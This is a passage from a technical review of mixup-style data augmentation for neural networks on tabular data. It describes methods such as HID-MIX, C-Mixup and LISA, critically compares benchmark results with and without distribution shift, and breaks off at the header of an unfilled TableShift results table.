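Packets, bytes and mean packet size always stay consistent if they form one group. Grouping features by statistical association might not put them together, because mean packet size may correlate only weakly with the number of packets, even though bytes and packets together determine it exactly. It is safer for someone who knows the formulas to define the groups by hand.

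Fang and colleagues developed these methods for models that generate artificial tables, not for classifiers. These generators sometimes copy their training data. Fang and colleagues count a generated row as a copy if its nearest training row is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this measure, up to 80% of one generator's rows for one dataset were copies. Swapping columns gives the generator more varied rows to learn from.

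A classifier may benefit less, because swaps within a class leave the space between classes empty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, filling that space accounted for most of mixup's gain. The two ideas could be combined, however, by swapping whole groups between rows of different classes and using the importance of each group to set the mixed label.

### Swapping positions within every column's embedding

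HID-MIX, the other method in ExcelFormer, swaps parts of the embeddings instead of whole columns. ExcelFormer represents each column by 256 numbers. HID-MIX works as follows:

1. Embed all the columns of two rows.
2. Draw λ and choose that share of the 256 positions at random.
3. In every column's embedding, keep the chosen positions from row A and take the others from row B.
4. Mix the labels with weights λ and 1−λ.

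Every column uses the same choice of positions. If position 17 comes from flow A, it does so in the embeddings of the protocol, the packet count, the byte count and the mean packet size. Each number in an embedding depends on a single value in the table, so the numbers at position 17 across all columns together encode the whole of flow A. Those at position 18 may encode the whole of flow B.

This keeps related values together within each position, so a computed column there still matches the columns it was computed from. The label also doesn't need importance weights, because every position includes both informative and useless columns. Chen and colleagues compare the effect to bagging, in which many models learn from different samples of the data and combine their predictions.

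In the therapy example with λ = 0.5, HID-MIX takes half of the numbers in the blended age embedding from the 10-year-old and half from the 70-year-old, rather than averaging them. The result generally doesn't match the embedding of a 40-year-old, in which all positions encode the same age, so the network can learn different answers for the blend and for a real 40-year-old.

HID-MIX still has some problems. The label is calculated as if all positions were equally informative, but a trained network may rely on some much more than on others. The protocol's embedding is part TCP and part UDP, which never happens in real data. The method also requires a network that gives each column its own long embedding, so it doesn't work with a simple network that takes raw values as input.

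Chen and colleagues found that using only FEAT-MIX or only HID-MIX could work better than using both on the same dataset. They tune α and whether to use FEAT-MIX, HID-MIX or neither. By default, α is 0.5, so most blends contain much more of one row than of the other.

### Mixing rows before the labels come in

A table often has many rows but few labels, because labelling a row can be much harder than recording it. For example, it is easy to log a network connection but harder to find out whether it was an attack. Pretraining uses the unlabelled rows to teach a neural network how the columns relate. Here, mixing creates an altered version of a row, and there may be no label to blend.

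Somepalli, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *SAINT*, use column swapping and hidden-layer mixup together:

1. Replace some of a row's columns with values from another row.
2. Embed the altered row and average its embeddings with those of another altered row.
3. Run the original and the altered version through the network to get a vector for each.
4. Train the network to recognise which original each altered version came from, and to reconstruct the original columns.

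The recognition part is a contrastive loss. In its basic form, the loss for a row with vector v is

−log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) )

where s⁺ is the similarity between v and the vector of the row's other version. The sum in the denominator runs over that version and the other rows in the batch, and the setting τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the right vector and 0.1 to two wrong ones gives a loss of 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be 1.10.

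Unrealistic blends matter less here because the network doesn't have to assign them a class. An inconsistent row is even useful for training, since the network has to use the packet count and the mean packet size to restore a swapped byte count. However, the altered row may contain more of its partner than of the original, and the network then has to match it to a row it hardly resembles. The network may also use capacity to reconstruct columns unrelated to the eventual target.

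Darabi, Fazeli and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Mixup*, assume that a small share of the rows has labels. They argue that mixing raw rows creates improbable examples, especially when some columns are categories, so they mix in a hidden layer:

1. Embed the categories and run the labelled rows through part of the network.
2. Average pairs from the same class, with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and a limit of at most 0.5.
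3. Train the network to place rows and blends of one class close together and away from other classes. Also train it to reconstruct the columns of all rows, with or without labels.
4. After some epochs, spread the known labels to unlabelled rows that lie nearby in the network's representation. Include these guessed labels in the training and refresh them at intervals.
5. Freeze this network and train a classifier on its output, now using mixup across all classes.

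Guessed labels can be wrong, and the next round of training then pulls those rows towards the wrong class. The method can also pull very different kinds of traffic together when a class is broad, such as an "attack" class that covers both password guessing and data theft. Finer labels would reduce this risk, and it might also help to pull together only those rows of a class that are already similar.

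*DeepIFSAC* (2025) also swaps entries between rows, but it applies CutMix to missing values and doesn't mix the labels. It replaces random entries with entries from another row and trains a network to recover the originals. Earlier methods often filled the gaps with zeros, which may be implausible for a column, whereas a value from another row is always one the column can take.

*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trains a network both to predict insurance claims and to detect which column embeddings have been replaced. During training, each column's embedding has a fixed chance of being replaced by the same column's embedding from a random row. The network estimates the probability that each column's embedding was replaced, and the loss is the ordinary prediction loss plus a weighted loss for these estimates.

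In this scheme, each swapped column can come from a different row. *Attention versus Contrastive Learning of Tabular Data* (2024) describes this as the difference between random feature corruption and CutMix, which takes all of a row's replacement values from one other row. This keeps the replacement values consistent with one another. When they come from several rows, even two replacement values may conflict, which makes the swaps easier to detect but the rows less realistic.

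Swap detection has trouble with common categories. If 90% of the rows share one category and the rest share another, a swap leaves the value unchanged 82% of the time. The network is then trained to report a swap it can't detect. Marking a column as swapped only if its value has changed could avoid this.

### Choosing partners with similar targets

*C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that mixing random pairs often produces badly wrong targets in regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. In one of its tests, on a table of aerofoil noise measurements, ordinary mixup raised the prediction error by 29%.

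C-Mixup keeps the blending formula and changes how the partners are chosen:

1. For row i, calculate the squared difference between its target and the target of every candidate row j.
2. Give each candidate a weight of exp(−(y_i − y_j)²/(2σ²)).
3. Draw a partner with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Draw λ from Beta(α, α) and blend the two rows and their targets as usual.

The bandwidth σ controls how strongly the choice favors rows with similar targets. Suppose σ is 5, row i has a target of 10, and three candidates have targets of 11, 15 and 30. The candidates' weights are 0.980, 0.607 and 0.0003, so their probabilities of being chosen are 61.8%, 38.2% and 0.02%. Ordinary mixup would choose each candidate a third of the time.

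With a very large σ, all candidates are equally likely and the method becomes ordinary mixup. With a very small σ, a row with a unique target is almost always paired with itself, which amounts to standard training. Yao and colleagues report that a wide range of σ values between these extremes worked well on the two datasets they examined.

If the target only rises or only falls along the line between two rows, its true value at the blend lies between the two rows' targets. Mixing rows with close targets therefore limits the error in the blended target. The C-Mixup paper's theory makes a similar assumption, that the target is an always-rising function of a weighted sum of the inputs. Under this assumption, the theorem shows that C-Mixup beats both ordinary mixup and pairing by similar inputs in at least one case, but it doesn't establish that C-Mixup always does.

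Without that assumption, C-Mixup can favor the wrong pairs. In the y = x² example, with training points at −1, 0 and 1, the most misleading blends combine −1 with 1, which have the same target. Under ordinary mixup, two of the nine ordered pairs combine them, or 22%. Under C-Mixup with a very small σ, the share rises to 33%, because each of the two points is paired with the other half of the time and with itself otherwise.

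For a table with a few numeric columns on comparable scales, pairing rows with similar inputs would avoid this. Yao and colleagues prefer to pair by target because distances between images or long series are slow to compute and often meaningless. Even with targets, a full matrix of pair weights for 100,000 rows has 10 billion entries, so large tables require calculating the weights in batches or sorting the rows by target.

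C-Mixup also doesn't change how columns are blended. Two flows with similar targets may still use different protocols, and their average still has a mean packet size that doesn't match its byte and packet counts. Since C-Mixup only selects which examples to mix, it can be combined with other ways of blending them. Yao and colleagues combined it with CutMix on images, and it can also be combined with column swapping on tables.

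## Benchmark comparisons on tabular data

A blended row can help training even if it could not occur in real data, so only experiments can show whether mixup improves accuracy on tables. In the experiments below, the test rows come from the same source as the training rows.

### Six small datasets in 2017

Zhang and colleagues tested mixup on six classification problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. They trained a network with two hidden layers, each with 128 units, for ten epochs in batches of 16 rows. The table gives the test error in percent.

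| Dataset | Standard training | Mixup | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 56.6 | 46.3 | 10.3 |
| Arcene | 57.6 | 48.0 | 9.6 |
| Iris | 21.3 | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| Phishing | 16.3 | 15.2 | 1.1 |
| Abalone | 74.0 | 73.6 | 0.4 |
| Htru2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The mixup network never did worse than the standard network. Mixup seems to have helped a lot on Arcene and Arrhythmia, though neither network learned much on those two datasets. Arrhythmia describes the heart recordings of 452 people, and 54% of the rows belong to the most common class, so always predicting that class gives an error of about 46%. The mixup network did no better than that, and the standard network did much worse. A random forest tested by Zhu and colleagues had an error of about 28% on the same data. On Arcene, which has two classes, the standard network did worse than random guessing.

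The Iris result also suggests that the standard network was poorly trained. The dataset contains 150 flowers of three species, and simple methods usually misclassify only a few percent of them. The standard network had an error of 21.3%. It trained for ten epochs, which on so few rows is at most 100 gradient steps. These results suggest that mixup can help a poorly trained network, but they are not evidence that it helps a well-trained one.

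### Forty datasets and thirteen regularisers

*Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets* (Kadra, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) provides the most informative comparison. It tests whether an ordinary neural network with the right combination of regularisers can beat decision trees on tabular data. Mixup was only one of the 13 regularisers the researchers considered, so they had no particular stake in its success.

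The study used 40 classification datasets with 452 to 416,188 rows and up to 2,001 columns. Two of these, Fashion-MNIST and a set of Devanagari characters, are images with one column per pixel. The network always had nine layers of 512 units and trained for 105 epochs. For each dataset, a search program spent up to four days trying combinations of regularisers, called "cocktails" in the paper. It trained the network on 60% of the rows and compared the combinations on another 20%. The network was then retrained with the best combination on both parts and tested on the remaining 20%.

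They also tested each regulariser alone, again tuning its settings for each dataset. Their measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Counting the results in the paper's appendix gives this comparison with the unregularised network:

| Regulariser used alone | Better | Equal | Worse | Median change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
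| Mixup | 29 | 3 | 8 | +0.8 |
| CutMix | 32 | 3 | 5 | +1.8 |
| Cut-Out | 28 | 1 | 11 | +1.1 |
| Dropout | 30 | 2 | 8 | +0.8 |

Cut-Out blanks out some of a row's columns and keeps the row's label. In a direct comparison, mixup beat Cut-Out on 20 datasets, lost on 18 and tied on two. Against CutMix, mixup won on 13, lost on 25 and tied on two.

If mixup made no difference, a result as lopsided as 29 to 8 would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. So mixup probably helps this network on average, but the typical gain is small and about the same as from dropout, an older and simpler method.

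Results for single datasets are much less reliable, because Kadra and colleagues used only one split of each dataset and didn't repeat the runs. The dataset Anneal, for example, has 898 rows in five classes, with only eight in the rarest. One or two of those eight end up in the test set, and misclassifying one lowers the balanced accuracy by at least ten points. Mixup's gain of 5.1 points on Anneal is therefore weak evidence that it helps on that dataset.

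The authors chose the learning rate and other fixed settings to suit the unregularised network, which puts mixup at a disadvantage. But they tuned mixup's strength for each dataset, which favours mixup because the unregularised network had nothing to tune. The search could choose very weak mixing, so tuning should prevent most cases where mixup does much worse than the unregularised network.

It didn't prevent all of them, as these examples of balanced accuracy in percent show:

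| Dataset | Plain network | Mixup | CutMix | Cut-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAE-9 | 87.50 | 94.44 | 95.37 | 93.06 |
| Helena | 16.84 | 23.62 | 24.10 | 23.43 |
| Fabert | 63.71 | 68.75 | 66.28 | 66.58 |
| Car | 97.44 | 99.37 | 99.04 | 97.64 |
| Connect-4 | 73.63 | 72.08 | 75.74 | 76.23 |
| Bank marketing | 78.08 | 74.09 | 85.76 | 85.71 |
| Jannis | 51.51 | 51.22 | 61.67 | 60.98 |
| Credit card fraud | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

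On Bank marketing and Jannis, swapping or blanking columns added roughly 8 to 10 points, while averaging rows didn't help. Connect-4 fits the argument against averaging categories, since each of its columns records which player, if either, occupies a square of the board. But the type of column alone doesn't predict which method will work, since Car's columns are also all categories and mixup did slightly better than CutMix there.

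Only 0.17% of the rows in the fraud dataset are fraudulent. Dropout and the three methods in the table did no better than 50% balanced accuracy, which a model gets by giving every row the same answer. Weight decay alone raised balanced accuracy to 92.3%.

Mixup also did little to improve the network's results against XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The plain network beat XGBoost on 15 of the 40 datasets, the network with mixup on 16, and the network with a full cocktail of regularisers on 26. Other regularisers can help much more than mixup. On the Arrhythmia dataset, mixup raised balanced accuracy from 38.0% to 42.2%, while skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, raised it to 53.4%, and the full cocktail raised it to 61.5%.

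The search did not choose mixup, or any other regulariser, for every dataset. Its choices are a poor guide to mixup's value because the software allowed only one of mixup, CutMix, Cut-Out and adversarial training at a time. Even if mixup improved on the plain network, the search could still choose CutMix instead. For the same reason, the study can't show whether combining mixup and CutMix works better than using either alone.

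Chen and colleagues describe the augmentation methods in this study as effective on only a limited number of datasets. That seems too harsh if "effective" means beating the plain network, but it is fairer if the word means a sizeable gain, since mixup added more than two points on only 11 of the 40 datasets.

### Tests by the designers of newer methods

Most later comparisons use mixup as a baseline. Researchers who propose an alternative have less reason to tune mixup well than to tune their own method, so their results for mixup deserve some caution.

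Zou, Verma and colleagues tested MixupE, their stronger version of mixup, on 15 UCI datasets. They used the same kind of network as in 2017 but trained it for 25 epochs in batches of 100 rows, averaged five runs and chose α on validation data. Mixup had a lower error than standard training on 11 datasets and a higher error on the other four.

The large gain on Arrhythmia disappeared. The error was 34.6% with standard training and 35.5% with mixup, both far below the 2017 figures. On Iris, the error was 9.1% with standard training and 8.1% with mixup, with a standard deviation of about seven points between runs. The larger batches probably meant fewer gradient steps on these two datasets than in 2017, so short training can't be the only reason the earlier networks did so badly.

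Nine of the 15 datasets describe handwritten digits or printed letters, either as pixels or as measurements of shapes and pen strokes. Mixup helped on eight of these nine but on only three of the other six. Its gain was larger than the standard deviations of both methods on six datasets, all of them digits or letters. On Letter, for example, the error fell from 4.56% to 3.71%. Much of the evidence for mixup on tabular data may therefore come from data that began as images or drawings. The authors also say that their results cover a subset of the tabular datasets, so the selection could favour mixup.

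MixupE had a lower error than mixup on ten of the 15 datasets. The difference was larger than the variation between runs for only two datasets, Mfeat-karhunen and Letter, and mixup was better on Letter. MixupE also had an extra setting to tune, so these results give little reason to prefer it for tabular data.

Two other groups compared augmentation methods on transformers for tables. Onishi and Megro used FT-Transformer, a common one, on 13 datasets, with ten different splits of each. Chen and colleagues used FT-Transformer and their own ExcelFormer. Both groups ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so a method that was best on every dataset would average 1. The ranks are comparable only within a column, because the first comparison included six methods and the others included five.

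| Augmentation | Onishi and Megro's test, FT-Transformer | Chen and colleagues' test, FT-Transformer | Chen and colleagues' test, ExcelFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.54 | 3.28 | 3.68 |
| Mixup | not tested | 3.80 | 3.46 |
| Manifold Mixup | 4.08 | not tested | not tested |
| CutMix | 3.08 | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| FEAT-MIX | not tested | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| HID-MIX | 2.92 | 2.24 | 2.36 |
| Random feature corruption | 2.85 | not tested | not tested |
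| Mask token replacement | 2.54 | not tested | not tested |

Onishi and Megro proposed mask token replacement, which replaces the embeddings of some columns with a learned placeholder and keeps the label. FEAT-MIX and HID-MIX led the other test, so in both papers the researchers' own methods performed best.

Average ranks don't show the size of the differences. Manifold Mixup beat no augmentation on 12 of the 13 datasets in the first test, but the largest gain on a classification dataset was 0.6 points, and the error on regression datasets fell by at most about 1.5%. Onishi and Megro say it performed similarly to no augmentation. They mixed rows only near the end of the network, so this isn't a test of ordinary mixup.

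The other methods sometimes made a larger difference. On a dataset of hand gestures, accuracy was 56.5% without augmentation, 56.6% with Manifold Mixup, 59.8% with CutMix, and 60.0% with HID-MIX. HID-MIX reached only 58.0% without mixed labels, so they account for more than half of its gain. Mixed labels were also important in the experiments on images.

Onishi and Megro ran a second test with labels for only a quarter of the training rows. They pretrained the network to recognise augmented versions of the same row. When they used Manifold Mixup as the augmentation, the network did worse on nine of the 13 datasets than it did without pretraining.

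Ordinary mixup appears only in the tests by Chen and colleagues, where it did worse than no augmentation on FT-Transformer and slightly better on ExcelFormer. The ranks varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.7 for these two options, so neither difference is strong evidence. Chen and colleagues also built their own methods on the premise that ordinary mixup suits tables badly. Their results for HID-MIX are more convincing because Onishi and Megro, who were promoting a rival method, also found that HID-MIX clearly beat no augmentation.

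Augmentation noticeably improved ExcelFormer's ranking against tree-based models. Chen and colleagues compared it with nine other models on 96 small datasets. Without augmentation, a tuned ExcelFormer had an average rank of 4.11, close to tuned XGBoost's 4.20. With HID-MIX and default settings, ExcelFormer's rank improved to 3.62, while XGBoost's was 4.29.

*Quantum-Informed Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Mixup Augmentation for Class-Imbalanced Expert Systems* (2025) tested a new network on 18 imbalanced tables and reported a more favourable result for mixup. Removing mixup made the network worse in every scenario of the ablation. The rest of the system was designed to work with mixup, so this doesn't show that adding mixup to an ordinary network would help.

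### Pretrained models that need no training on the user's table

By 2026, the strongest models on small and medium-sized tables did not have to train on the user's data at all. The best-known family is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. It works like this:

1. The developers generate a large number of artificial tables from random causal models, which are sets of equations in which some columns determine others.
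2. They train a transformer to predict labels in these tables from other, labelled rows.
3. A user gives the finished model a table of labelled rows together with some new rows. The model predicts the new labels without changing its weights.

Mixup changes the examples a model sees during gradient updates, and the third step involves no gradient updates. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN to materials research and reports that TabPFN requires no fine-tuning or weight updates and takes a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

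TabPFN's pretraining uses gradient steps, but its developers can generate new tables when they need more data, so they have less reason to blend existing rows. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists artificial tables as the pretraining data for the main TabPFN versions, and it also lists one variant that continues training on real tables.

A user could still add blended rows to the table in the third step, but TabPFN-3.5 represents each class by a separate learned embedding, so it has no built-in way to accept a label of 70% A and 30% B.

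According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), pretrained models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables. Four months later, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first place among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The top ten were all either pretrained models with default settings or heavily optimised automated systems. Prior Labs ran these tests on its own product. It attributes the new version's gains to better encodings of table cells, a wider network, joint training on classification and regression, and more suitable artificial tables, and does not list mixup among the causes.

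Mixup could still be useful when someone fine-tunes a pretrained model on a particular table. The closest evidence comes from *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Bühler, Purucker and Hutter, 2026), which fine-tuned a pretrained model called Mitra on 33 TabArena datasets, with at most 600 training rows from each. The median gain over the original model, on a normalised scale, was 0.10 with real rows alone and 0.12 with an equal mixture of real rows and artificial rows from a causal model fitted to the table. Fine-tuning on artificial rows alone made the typical result slightly worse.

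The advantage of 0.02 is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.98 and 0.63. The mixture of real and artificial rows had the lower standard deviation, so the artificial rows may have improved stability more than accuracy. CausalMixFT, the method from Bühler and colleagues, combines real and artificial rows in a batch but doesn't average them as mixup does. Whether mixup itself helps in this setting is an open question. Pretrained image models gained little or nothing from mixup during fine-tuning, which is a reason to start without it.

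On BeyondArena, a benchmark with tables of up to a million rows, Prior Labs found that tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks trained from scratch still did best on the largest datasets, with more than about 100,000 rows. Mixup still seems to help at this size. In the study by Kadra and colleagues, it beat the plain network on six of the eight datasets with more than 100,000 rows, with a median gain of one point over all eight. CutMix is the better first choice for such a network, but mixup is also easy to try.

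## Benchmarks in which test data differ from training data

Mixup may raise a model's score by a point on rows from a source seen in training and still fail at a new hospital or in a later year. To test this, researchers need data labeled by domain, such as hospital or year. They reserve one or more domains for the final test only and compare mixup with standard training on the same split.

### How such a benchmark works

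Someone has to choose α, the learning rate and other settings, and looking at the test domain while choosing would defeat the purpose. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three rules for this choice:

- **Training-domain validation:** set aside part of every training domain and pick the settings with the highest accuracy there.
- **Leave one domain out:** train several times, each time without one of the training domains, and pick the settings that do best on the missing ones.
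- **Oracle:** pick the settings that do best on data from the test domain. This isn't a valid test, but it shows how much a better choice could gain.

The choice of rule can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. On Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains, a method called invariant risk minimisation reached 51.8% accuracy under the first rule and 70.2% with the oracle. Standard training reached 52.0% and 58.5% respectively.

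Average accuracy can hide a failure in a small group. If a model is right on 98% of the rows in a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 40% of the remaining rows, its average accuracy is about 95%. Many benchmarks therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, which here would be 40%. A group is often one class within one domain, such as landbirds photographed over water.

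This score suits subpopulation shift, where the test data contain groups seen in training but in different proportions. In a domain shift, the test data come from a domain that was not in the training data.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed from seven image datasets and held out one domain at a time for testing. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. On all datasets except the two of digit images, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with the usual crops, flips and colour changes.

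DomainBed uses inter-domain mixup, which blends examples from random pairs of domains. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors, for models selected by training-domain validation.

| Dataset | What changes between domains | Standard training | Inter-domain mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.9 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digit | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 |
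| VLCS | photo collection | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |
| PACS | art, cartoon, photo, sketch | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.3 ± 0.5 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product photo, ordinary photo | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 48.9 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | six styles of image | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 39.6 ± 0.1 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 67.1 |

The average difference is only 0.1 points because gains on some datasets cancel losses on others. Some of these differences are probably real, since Mixup gained 0.9 to 1.5 points on Office-Home under all three selection rules and lost 1.3 to 1.6 on DomainNet. On PACS and Terra Incognita, whether Mixup helped or hurt depended on the rule.

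Dataset size may explain the contrast between Office-Home and DomainNet. DomainNet is much larger, and mixing also helped most with scarce data in the ordinary image experiments. The kind of shift doesn't explain the contrast, since both benchmarks include photographs and drawings.

Averages over test domains can also be misleading. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists results for an image dataset on which mixup raised average accuracy from 46.1% to 47.9%. All of that gain came from one of the four test domains, where accuracy rose from 49.8% (±4.4 points) to 59.6%. Accuracy on the other three changed by +0.1, −1.0 and −1.8 points.

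No method in DomainBed beat standard training by more than one point on average. When tuned as carefully as the other methods, standard training also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. Some of the gains reported before 2020 may therefore be due to weak baselines.

### LISA: choosing pairs to break a spurious correlation

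Mixing random pairs does little to weaken a spurious correlation. Suppose class A is 80% green and 20% red, class B is the reverse, and both classes are equally common. Then 32% of random pairs combine a green A with a red B, so colour and label change together as they usually do in the data. Only 2% combine a red A with a green B, which reverses the usual link between colour and label.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, proposed a form of selective mixup called LISA, which restricts the pairs in one of two ways:

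1. **Same class, different domains.** A green A meets a red A. The label stays A while the colour varies.
2. **Same domain, different classes.** A green A meets a green B. The colour stays green while the label varies with λ.

With same-class pairs, every blend combines one green and one red example. Since λ and 1−λ have the same distribution, the share of green is distributed identically in both classes, so colour no longer predicts the label.

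For each batch, LISA chooses between the two kinds of pair at random, with a probability the user tunes. Yao and colleagues used both kinds equally often on three datasets with strong spurious correlations. They used only same-class pairs on CivilComments, which has eight domains, and in all their tests on new domains.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Upweighting means giving rare groups more weight in training, without mixing anything.

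| Dataset and spurious cue | Standard training | Upweighting | Mixup | Mixup and upweighting | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digit colour) | 0.0 | 66.0 | 3.1 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 56.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.8 | 83.3 | 46.4 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| CivilComments (groups mentioned) | 56.0 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 72.6 |

LISA's gains are large, but upweighting alone achieves 80% to 95% of each. LISA's pairing rule also makes rare combinations more frequent, and *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) attributes part of the benefit of such rules to this resampling. Plain mixup clearly helped only on CivilComments, and it reduced performance on the worst group in Waterbirds and CelebA.

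Protecting the worst group usually had a price. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 97.0% with standard training and 91.8% with LISA.

The researchers also trained a second model to guess the domain from the first model's outputs, to check whether the first model still carried information about the domain. On Colored MNIST, the second model guessed correctly 83% of the time after standard training, 92% after mixup and 58% after LISA. Mixup raised the second model's accuracy on three of the four datasets, and LISA lowered it on all four. On datasets without a spurious correlation, however, plain mixup beat both LISA and standard training.

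Yao and colleagues also prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than standard training or plain mixup when the spurious correlation is strong enough. The proof covers linear classifiers trained with squared error on normally distributed groups and assumes that the two classes differ in the same way in every domain.

One of the theorem's conditions limits how far apart the classes can be. If λ comes from a symmetric distribution and the classes are as far apart within a domain as they appear in the training data as a whole, they can be at most one standard deviation apart. The theorem then applies only to classes that overlap so heavily that every linear classifier has a worst-group error of at least 31%.

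LISA needs classes, so it doesn't apply directly to regression. C-Mixup is the natural counterpart because it favours pairs of rows with similar targets, but it ignores domain labels. If most rows with similar targets come from the same domain, C-Mixup rarely mixes rows across domains and does little to weaken the correlation between domain and target.

### WILDS: new hospitals, regions and reviewers

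WILDS is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. Yao and colleagues compared LISA with plain mixup on four WILDS datasets and on MetaShift, a separate set of photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. When LISA used CutMix or hidden-layer mixup instead of averaging inputs, plain mixup did the same. The figures are percentages, with the spread over ten runs for Camelyon17 and three runs for the other datasets.

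| Dataset | Test data | Score | Standard training | Mixup | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | new hospital | average | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 71.2 ± 5.3 | 77.1 ± 6.5 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | later years | worst region | 32.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 0.5 | 35.5 ± 0.7 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | new laboratory batches | average | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 31.9 ± 0.8 |
| Amazon (reviews) | new reviewers | 10th percentile of reviewers | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 0.0 |
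| MetaShift (photographs) | new backgrounds | worst group | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 51.3 ± 0.7 | 54.2 ± 0.7 |

Plain mixup was clearly better than standard training only on FMoW and clearly worse on RxRx1. LISA had the highest score on all five datasets, but its gain on Camelyon17 is hardly larger than the spread between runs. Mixing only examples from the same class and hospital scored 75.5% on Camelyon17, so mixing across hospitals may not matter much.

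On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, Yao and colleagues let LISA pair any two examples of the same class, from any domain, because this worked best. They suggest that class and domain are only weakly linked in these datasets. On RxRx1, LISA therefore differs from plain mixup only in never blending two classes, and this change alone added 5.4 points. On CIFAR-10, however, mixing only within classes lost most of mixup's benefit. RxRx1 has 1,139 classes, and blends between them may be harder to learn from.

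LISA's advantage grew with the size of the shift. On four versions of MetaShift, with test backgrounds increasingly unlike the training backgrounds, LISA beat standard training by 1.2, 1.3, 2.1 and 4.3 points. All these results come from LISA's designers, who had more reason to tune their own method than the alternatives.

### Wild-Time: training on the past

LISA did less well in *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a later benchmark with the same first author, Huaxiu Yao. The researchers trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. They chose settings using held-out data from the training years and ran each method three times. The table shows performance on the later years in percent, with standard deviations in brackets. Every row gives accuracy except mortality, which gives the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.

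| Task | Standard training | Mixup | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook photos | 79.5 (6.2) | 76.7 (1.4) | 83.7 (4.6) |
| Land use from satellite images | 54.1 (0.3) | 53.7 (0.5) | 52.3 (0.4) |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3 (3.5) | 58.8 (4.0) | 56.9 (1.0) |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 (9.0) | 73.7 (7.8) | 76.3 (8.9) |
| News category from headlines | 70.4 (1.2) | 71.2 (1.2) | 70.0 (0.6) |
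| Research field from paper titles | 45.9 (1.0) | 45.1 (0.7) | 47.8 (0.5) |

On test data from later years, Mixup scored higher than standard training on two tasks and lower on four, and none of the six differences exceeds the larger of the two standard deviations. Mixup also scored lower on five of the six tasks when the test data came from the training years, so its weak results on later data don't suggest a problem specific to that data.

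In Wild-Time, LISA improved results on three tasks and worsened them on three. This version mixed examples of the same class without using domain labels, so its pairing rule did not target changes over time. On satellite images it lost 1.7 points, although it had gained about three on FMoW in WILDS, which uses the same source of images but measures performance on the worst region.

The hospital tasks are the closest to tabular data, since each input is a patient's list of diagnosis and treatment codes. Their results are also among the noisiest, and a standard deviation of nine points over three runs could hide a substantial improvement or decline.

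Mixup probably won't help much under steady drift, because a blend always lies between two training examples. If a column's highest value was 10 in the first year, 12 in the second and 14 in the third, no blend reaches the 16 that the trend suggests for the fourth.

### TableShift: the main test on tables

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health care, finance, education and public policy. The tasks were chosen because well-tuned tree-based models did measurably worse on them outside the training domains. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for predicting income in another region to 34.5 points for predicting pupils' answers at new schools.

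Gardner and colleagues tested inter-domain mixup, the same variant as in DomainBed, on an ordinary network. It needs at least two training domains, so it could not be used on five of the tasks. They also skipped the task on pupils' answers, because its roughly 700 training schools made such methods impractical. They tuned each method's settings over 100 trials, judging the results on data from the training domains.

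The table shows percent accuracy on the new domain. The "commonest answer" column shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer in the test data.

| Task | New domain | Commonest answer | Ordinary network | With inter-domain mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
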